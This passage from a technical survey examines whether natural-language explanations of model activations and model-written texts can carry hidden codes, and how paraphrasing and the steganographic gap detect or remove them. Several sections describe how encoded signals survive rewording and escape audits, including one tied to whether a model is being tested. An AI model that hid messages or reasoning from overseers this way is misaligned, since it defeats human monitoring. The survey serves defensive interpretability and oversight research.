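The NLA's reader judged each account by converting it and the description into vectors and measuring their similarity. The linear probe, a simple statistical model, predicted a numerical summary of the conversation from the activation. When the true account was reworded, neither judge's gain on close rivals was distinguishable from zero.

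Gemma's results were similar. A language model with Gemma's descriptions gained 77% when the rivals came from other conversations and 26% when they were close to the true account. Both models' descriptions were good enough to recognise a conversation but contained few of the details that distinguish a true account from a similar false one.

Denamganaï's proposed explanation is that training compares each reconstruction with a single activation, so a description never has to rule out a close alternative. Two descriptions that differ in one claim are nearly identical texts, and the reader may convert them into nearly identical vectors. This remains a conjecture. The descriptions may also be too short to include many details, and some details seem hard to recover even from the activation, given the probe's low score.

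*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) provides further evidence that reconstruction depends mostly on the general subject. Dingeto changed one claim at a time in descriptions from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the method detected only 28% of the topics known to be in the activations when it was checked against them. Still, a person who relies on a specific claim may often be relying on something the machine reader barely uses.

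No people took part in Denamganaï's tests, so the language model's gain is only an estimate of what a person could learn. The near-perfect score with the full conversation is also partly a result of how the test was made, because a model reading the conversation had already filtered out doubtful rivals.

### What the conversation cannot settle

Nobody needs an NLA to find out what a conversation was about. Let T be the conversation up to the point where the NLA reads the activation h, let Z be the description, and let Y be whether some account of the conversation is true. Denamganaï proves that

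I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T),

where I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The model computes the activation from the conversation, and the writer produces the description from the activation. Neither step can add information about what the conversation contained.

An NLA could contribute more when the conversation does not contain the answer, such as when the question is why a model gave a particular reply. To test this, Denamganaï gave Qwen multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a professor's opinion. If Qwen switched to the hinted option, the hint had caused the answer. In the control prompts, the same hint pointed to the option Qwen had already chosen. The two kinds of transcript look alike and can be told apart only by checking the first run.

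The activation contained some of this information. On one set of questions, a probe ranked a case where the hint had caused the answer above a control case 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. No judge that used the descriptions improved by more than 8% at deciding whether the hint had caused the answer.

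All these descriptions came from the point just before the answer. Qwen's descriptions at the end of the hint mentioned the hint's content whether or not it later changed the answer. Other NLAs may do better. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal that a hint misled a model, and scores on this test improved early in training.

### Changing the reader

The descriptions might contain the missing details, encoded in a private convention. Researchers can test for this by giving the descriptions to a reader that did not train with the writer. That reader should be able to use the ordinary meaning of the text, but not anything that depends on the convention.

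Dingeto first applied this test to small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes. Each text came from filling in the blanks of a fixed template, so the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. One pair used the word for a blank that the target model had not reached yet. That word could not have described anything in the activation, so the pair used it only as a signal.

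Changing the coded words affected the reconstruction 53% to 89% of the time with the original reader, but only 8% to 23% of the time with a separately trained reader. True claims still affected the reconstruction, so the new reader was not simply worse. This is strong evidence that the standard objective can produce a private code, though only in small models with a very restricted language. Dingeto also trained an NLA on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The words in its descriptions affected the reconstruction 48% of the time but were true only 6% of the time. This is consistent with a code, but a separately trained reader might have responded to the same false words.

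Denamganaï swapped the readers of the two released NLAs, so that Gemma's reader processed Qwen's descriptions and vice versa. The table shows how much more each NLA's own reader gained than the other NLA's reader when rejecting close rivals.

| Descriptions | Own reader's lead, original wording | Own reader's lead, true account reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.3 points | −5.3 points |
| Gemma | 12.2 points | −18.0 points |

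Neither difference for Qwen was statistically significant, so the test found no sign of a private convention there. With the original wording, Gemma's own reader did significantly better than Qwen's, which suggests that the Gemma pair shared a convention that Qwen's reader missed. When the true account was reworded, however, Gemma's reader fell below its floor and Qwen's reader did significantly better. This reversal, for which Denamganaï has no explanation, weakens the evidence for a convention.

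Private conventions do not explain why the descriptions failed to separate close accounts. An NLA's own reader shares any convention its writer has developed, so if the missing details had been in a code, that reader should have been able to separate the accounts that the language model could not. But it gained only about 18% for Qwen and 22% for Gemma with the original wording, and showed no reliable gain once the true account was reworded.

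The test could still have missed a small code, because comparing whole vectors can hide a difference that affects only a few directions. Denamganaï suggests training a more sensitive comparison on the reader's output. The two NLAs may also have learned the same habits from summaries written by Claude, and an outside reader would then understand those habits too. The exchange would also miss a code about something that none of the accounts mentioned, whereas Dingeto's test could detect it by changing the words directly.

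### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a description in ordinary English can succeed without explaining anything. In their example, the description is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The word list identifies the state, while the rest is a claim about what the state does.

If the reader can rebuild the activation from the words alone, someone could delete the claim about softening bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the user's social class. The score would change only as far as the edit changed the reconstructed vector. Describing the state's purpose correctly would not in itself raise the score.

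They contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature for Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, replacing it should not have changed the answer, so the experiment could have disproved the explanation. Reconstruction offers no similar test of what an internal state does. "The Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" identify Texas equally well, but only the second phrase suggests how the model got from the question to the answer.

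Anthropic changed Claude's behaviour by editing descriptions. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words led the reader to a different state, and that this state influenced Claude's choice. But they argue that the state could have been a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or merely a tendency towards certain numbers. Similarly, in tests where the descriptions suggested that Claude recognised an evaluation, they argue that the underlying state might have tracked artificial-looking prompts without any belief about being tested.

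This argument is strong against taking claims about beliefs literally, but weaker against claims that make a specific prediction. When researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and the couplet then ended in "mouse", this supported the claim that Claude had been planning a rhyme. Šekrst and Geld themselves recommend this kind of check for claims about what a state does. Anthropic advises users to confirm claims by other means, but Šekrst and Geld doubt that this is always possible, because nobody has an independent record of a deployed model's hidden motives.

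A claim that people understand but the machine does not use in the reconstruction is the reverse of hidden content. In both cases, what people learn from the text differs from what the machine uses.

### What carries over to background text

The relabelling proof depends on a reader that can adopt whatever meanings the writer uses. Imitative generalization is designed to prevent this, because people's judgements train the stand-in reader f. Suppose a search relabels a background text z as σ(z), and a new reader g undoes the change:

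g(y | x, σ(z)) = f(y | x, z).

The new pair predicts the training data D exactly as well as the old one. But people reading σ(z) do not undo the change, so training on their judgements would penalise g for undoing it.

In the dog-breed example, suppose all the dogs other than huskies are malamutes, and the guide swaps the two names. People who were right 90% of the time would now be right 10% of the time. If they stayed as confident as before, their average loss would rise from 0.469 to about 3.0 bits per photo. A faithful stand-in reader would have the same loss, so over 1,000 photos the swapped guide would score about 2,500 bits worse than the original.

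This protection disappears if the reader stops using words with their human meanings, for example because developers tuned it on the true labels. The guide and reader could then both use "husky" to mean malamute, and the guide would predict D as well as before. People who knew what huskies look like would still give the swapped guide a lower prior score. But on a less familiar subject, people might find both versions equally plausible. They would then get 90% of the target data D* wrong using a guide that had scored well in the search.

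Comparing people's accuracy with the reader's on a few photos from D would easily expose such a swap. A swap of "large" and "big" would be much harder to notice because it leaves people's answers unchanged.

The false-start experiment carries over less directly, because the human prior score would count against claims that people found implausible.

Šekrst and Geld's distinction applies more closely. Like the word "big" in the dog guide, a background text can raise a model's score merely by identifying a rule the model already has. An instruction to "use the rule that worked on last winter's photos" might be enough for a model that had learned from those photos, but a person who had never seen them could only guess. If the model had to rely on that person's judgements, it would have to guess too. An instruction to judge coats the way a breeder does also only points to a rule, but a breeder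 could follow it. Whether such a text is legible therefore depends on what the people using it already know.

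## Paraphrasing and other ways to remove or measure hidden content

The simplest defence against hidden content is to have someone else reword the text. If a second model rewrites a dog guide from its claims alone, the original writer no longer chooses between "large" and "big", so the reader can't infer anything from that word about what the original writer knew.

An ideal paraphraser's wording depends only on the claims and on chance. Every guide that makes the same claims then has the same range of possible rewrites, so the amount of information that word choice and order could carry falls from 161 bits to zero. Real paraphrasers don't achieve this because they copy some phrases and sometimes change the claims.

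### The first measurements

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, made the first measurements of how much hidden information survives rewording. They began by showing that a code could help a model. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer political questions in line with a user's views, which it had to infer from the user's birth year and opinion of a past president. The model matched the user 54% of the time when it answered immediately, and 80% when it first wrote one of 18 bland opening sentences, each standing for a different election year. A randomly chosen opening sentence did not help, so the gain came from the code.

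Training used 2,000 demonstrations of this code, and in two of the six runs the model did not learn to use it accurately. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that models learn to hide a known message much more easily than they learn to reason in hidden form. That difficulty does little to prevent hidden content in background text, because a guide only has to carry a message and the reader can do its reasoning elsewhere.

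The main experiment tested paraphrasing against codes that the researchers built themselves.

1. An encoder received a question and a random string of bits, and wrote an answer that concealed the string.
2. GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answer.
3. A decoder that knew the code tried to recover the string.
4. GPT-4 compared the answers with a reference answer, to check whether the code or the rewording had lowered their quality.

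The encoders were programs that could call language models any number of times. Roger and Greenblatt expected them to hide information better than the models of the time, which would make the results conservative estimates. They tested six codes on 256 open-ended instructions and 254 mathematics questions.

If the decoder recovers the whole of an n-bit string a fraction f of the time, and otherwise learns nothing, the capacity in bits per answer is

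C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)].

For example, if a 30-bit string is recovered intact 5% of the time, the formula gives a capacity of about 1.2 bits. The formula doesn't count partly recovered strings, so it can underestimate capacity, but two other methods gave similar results.

Before rewording, some codes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Rewording almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. In the main tests, only the codes that damaged the answers most carried more than 1 bit after rewording.

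The figure applies only to these six codes. An open-ended answer from Llama 2, one of the models tested, involved about 783 bits of choice, so a better code could have hidden much more information. Roger and Greenblatt also acknowledged that, during long training, a model might find codes that people would not think of.

The loss of quality depended on the task. On the mathematics questions, the paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, so the weaker model was not simply solving the problems again. On the open-ended instructions, performance fell by 8%. At October 2023 prices, paraphrasing added about 5% to the cost of a GPT-4 answer and 50% to the time it took.

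Three bits per kilobyte is very little for a single answer, but it adds up over a long background text. A dog guide of 1,000 words, or about 6 kilobytes, could still carry 18 bits, and one of them is enough to switch on the snow rule. At the same rate, a gigabyte of background text could carry about 3 million bits.

As a rough guide, the Occam bound implies that with a billion examples in D, choosing among 2^(3 million) wordings could raise accuracy on D at most about 3 percentage points above accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The remaining bits could therefore memorise very little of D, but they could still switch on a great many rules that hold in D and fail in D*.

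### Rewording a finished text

Developers can reword a text after training and check whether a model does worse with the new version. If it does not, the exact words probably did not matter. Lanham and colleagues applied this test to written reasoning about mathematics and logic in 2023 and found that models were not sensitive to its phrasing. Anthropic's rewriting tests for NLAs use the same idea.

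In 2025, Fabien Roger described a more elaborate test for codes that a model learned during reinforcement learning, and Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6. Another model paraphrases the trained model's correct reasoning. Developers then train two copies of the model from before reinforcement learning, one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on the paraphrases performs worse, the original wording may have contained a code.

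Anwar and colleagues argue that both outcomes are ambiguous. If the copies perform equally well, there may have been no code, a code may have survived the paraphrasing, or the first copy may have had too few examples to learn it. If the second copy performs worse, the paraphraser may have removed either a code or useful reasoning. Roger had also noted that both steps complicate the interpretation.

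To find out how well paraphrasing works in such a test, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to hide a fact about loan applicants in summaries of their applications, and to use that fact when it later read the summaries. One of the codes was the choice between "employment" and "job". The model made the right decision every time with the original summaries and 84% of the time after a mild paraphrase. When the paraphraser was told to disrupt every possible channel, the figure fell to 38%. Guessing would give 50%, so the thorough paraphrase must have reversed the signal more often than it preserved it.

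The researchers planted these codes with explicit examples. Codes that emerge during ordinary training may be noisier and easier to disrupt. The experiment therefore shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail on codes that emerge that way.

### Rewording during training

Paraphrasing can also be part of training. The reader then receives only the reworded text, and the writer is rewarded according to how well the reader does with it, so the writer gains no reward from a code that rewording destroys.

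However, training rewards any signal that gets through. Suppose a guide's word choices are each between two options, and a paraphraser replaces 90% of them at random. Each choice then matches the original 55% of the time, so a single choice carries almost no signal. But if the writer repeats one bit across 100 choices, a reader that follows the majority recovers it about 84% of the time. With 1,000 choices, it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. Training could find such a code gradually, because each choice that carries the bit makes recovery slightly more likely. A paraphraser that is good enough for a test may therefore be too weak for use in training.

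Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggested training NLAs with paraphrased descriptions. A later proposal from 2026 would have several models unrelated to Claude rewrite each description in turn before the reader receives it, so that a code would have to survive all their writing styles. This should add little to the cost of training the writer and reader. A drawback acknowledged in the proposal is that Anthropic's rewriting tests would then fail to detect an NLA that had learned to hide something in the meaning of its descriptions.

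The proposal included no experiment, and nobody appears to have published a trial of it. Paraphrasing would be difficult in practice because NLAs rely heavily on quoting the end of the source text. Paraphrasers would have to leave the quotations alone, so the writer could still hide content in its choice of quotations. Paraphrasing would also not correct an NLA that had swapped the meanings of "reward" and "penalty". A paraphraser might change "expects a penalty" to "anticipates punishment", and the reader would still rebuild the state for expecting a reward.

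Trials of related methods have had partial success. Adding noise to CycleGAN's maps during training cut the measure of hidden information by almost half. Anwar and colleagues describe tandem training, a 2025 method from West and colleagues, in which a weaker model with fixed weights occasionally supplies words in a stronger model's reasoning. The stronger model therefore has to reason in a way the weaker one can continue. Tandem training made the stronger model less accurate, though still more accurate than the weaker one. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that rewording from the first exchange made it harder for AI agents to develop a shared code but did not prevent it.

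Other researchers have tried changing the training objective instead of the text. In the small models that Dingeto trained on artificial stories, two natural changes to NLA training failed to prevent private codes. One reduced the distance between the target model's internal state and its reconstruction, which removed information that a probe had been able to read from the state. A third approach succeeded by training the target model itself, together with simple linear readouts of known facts. This makes those facts easy to check but doesn't ensure the same for facts that developers did not include.

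In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the objective to reduce invented details and poor writing. The reader in an ordinary NLA makes a single best guess at the activation, so two descriptions can imply different things and still earn the same reward. For example, a quantity that is always +1 or −1 can have the same average and variance as one that follows a bell curve around 0. The new method, Flow-NLA, has the reader model the whole range of activations that fit a description. This rewards the writer for distinguishing such cases, but decoding a hidden signal would still help the reader.

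### Measuring how much a code helps

Inspecting a text cannot always reveal a code, because perfectly secure steganography is possible in theory. Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* describes a proof that machine-written messages can carry secrets and still be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The steganographic gap, which Anwar and colleagues introduced in February 2026, avoids this problem by measuring how much more a text helps a receiver that knows the code than a sentinel that does not.

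Let X be the question, Y the correct answer and Z the text. A utility function u scores each answer. For a group V of possible readers, the best average score without the text is

U(V; X) = max E[u(Y, d(X))], with the maximum taken over every reader d in V.

U(V; X, Z) is the best average score when the readers also have the text. The usefulness of the text to the group is the difference:

I(V) = U(V; X, Z) − U(V; X).

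This cannot be negative, because a reader is free to ignore the text. The steganographic gap is

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel).

Dividing Δ by I(receiver) gives the share of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel cannot obtain.

In the dog-guide example, the receiver gains 49 points on D and the sentinel 40, so about 18% of the receiver's benefit is hidden.

The gap can also be calculated using the log-probability of the correct answer as the score. The receiver then gains 0.919 bits per photo and the sentinel gains 0.531, so the gap is 0.388 bits. Over 1,000 photos, that adds up to 388 bits, which is how much the word "big" raised the guide's score in the search. Measured this way, the gap is the advantage that hidden content gives a text over an otherwise identical one.

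The result depends on the questions, even when the guide stays the same. On D*, the receiver follows the snow and gains nothing, while the sentinel still gains 40 points, so the gap is −40 points. An auditor looking for a positive gap would find one on D but not on D*.

Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to train a paraphraser. The receiver had learned to keep track of a coin by writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails, code words the sentinel had not learned. The paraphraser received more reward as the gap shrank and a penalty whenever its rewording turned one of the receiver's correct answers into a wrong one. They trained a second paraphraser with the same penalty but no reward for shrinking the gap.

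| Reasoning that the readers received | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.2 points | 3.5 points | 93% |
| Paraphrased, trained without the gap | 51.2 points | 4.5 points | 91% |
| Paraphrased, trained to shrink the gap | 51.1 points | 48.0 points | 6% |

The successful paraphraser made the hidden information readable without removing it. This would be a good outcome for a background text, because a hidden rule about snow would appear in plain words and people could reject it. But the code in this experiment consisted of four conspicuous words, and the paraphraser's instructions warned that code words might be present. The researchers also knew that their receiver used a code, and they had correct answers for scoring both readers.

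### The choice of comparison reader

The gap is a fair measure of hidden content only if the receiver and sentinel would benefit equally from a text without a code. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, a text contains a noisy but open hint. A capable receiver uses it to raise its accuracy from 50% to 69%, while a sentinel that always gives the same answer stays at 50%. The gap is 19 points even though nothing is hidden.

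A code can also go undetected if the sentinel is weak. On school mathematics problems, ordinary written reasoning raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32% to 91%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter version from 15% to 93%. The smaller model gained more because it started lower, so using it as the sentinel produced a gap of −19 points. A code that gave the receiver 15 extra points would have gone unnoticed.

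A sentinel may also do badly for reasons unrelated to its ability. In a test with enciphered reasoning, GPT-5 often returned an empty answer, which made the gap look larger. In another test, a sentinel's accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it first restated an unfamiliar kind of summary in its own style. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels, because a gap that persists with capable sentinels is better evidence of a code.

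Comparing several language models does not help detect hidden content if they all share an association that people lack. Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment in which a model learned to describe English loan applicants more negatively. The sentinel and the trained model both predicted the loan decisions from the summaries with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. In the original experiment, much longer training eventually led to a private code that an untrained model could not use as well as the trained model could.

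The researchers suggest that people, or models that approximate human understanding, could serve as a fixed standard. This standard suits background text well, as long as the comparison uses questions people can answer once they understand the text.

Even with a well-matched sentinel, the gap can be zero when a text has hidden content. Suppose the text contains a hidden bit S, and the correct answer is "yes" when S differs from another bit, W, which might indicate whether the model is being tested. If W is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a receiver that decodes S can only guess without W, but can answer every question correctly when given W. An audit that left out W would find no gap, though the gap could be as large as 50 points in use.

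Anwar and colleagues also prove that, for any finite list of audit tasks, some hidden message would go undetected. Adding tasks can reduce the number of undetected messages but can't eliminate them. This limit matters for imitative generalization because developers have correct answers for D but not for D*. An audit on D could miss a code that affects only the questions in D*.

### What rewording loses and leaves behind

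Thorough rewording can destroy information that people need. Anwar and colleagues used a language model to compare loan summaries with their paraphrases. By that comparison, the mild paraphraser damaged the content of 3% of the summaries and the thorough one 16%. The thorough paraphraser changed $11,457 to "more than $11,000", 12 years to "a decade and a half", and a figure for annual expenses to a monthly one. When the summaries contained no code, these changes lowered a model's accuracy from 67% to 59% on applications that it should have rejected.

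Light rewording can change details too. In one of Roger and Greenblatt's published examples, the original answer gives the probability of drawing two cards as 1/20 and the paraphrase gives 1/208. The paraphraser corrected a multiplication mistake, but in doing so changed the claim it was supposed to preserve.

Developers can check each paraphrase before using it. Denamganaï replaced quotations with placeholders and kept a rewording only if one model judged it equivalent to the original and another found that each version implied the other. This should catch the last step in Irving's series of husky descriptions, because a dog can be closely related to wolves without looking like them. But strict checks favour light rewording, which leaves more of the writer's choices in place.

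Some choices are too hard for a paraphraser to replace. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser that was too weak to read or preserve a code, but a weak model may also be unable to think of a different example for an abstract idea or tell whether two steps in a program can safely be swapped. They suggested penalising texts that use an unusual example where a standard one exists. For a dog guide, developers could similarly require measurements to come from a published breed standard.

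A paraphraser can also share a private convention with the reader. If it always chose "big" over "large", it would put "big" in every guide and switch on the snow rule each time. The search could no longer gain by choosing between the words, but the reader would still rely on snow, so its scores would be a poor measure of the advice's quality. The experiments on paraphrased training data suggest a further risk, since models passed on a preference for dolphins through the way they reworded unrelated sentences. A paraphraser for background text should therefore not be trained on D or share starting weights with the writer or reader.

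The choice of which true things to say is harder to control. A faithful paraphrase keeps every claim, so it also keeps any information conveyed by the choice of claims. Anwar and colleagues found in 2026 that signals carried by the ideas in a text can survive ordinary rewording. If a guide has room for 20 of 40 equally useful facts, they can be chosen in about 138 billion ways, enough to carry 37 bits.

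Developers could remove this signal by having someone else decide which facts to include. But the search is supposed to learn from D which facts about huskies matter, so this would also remove that knowledge from the guide.
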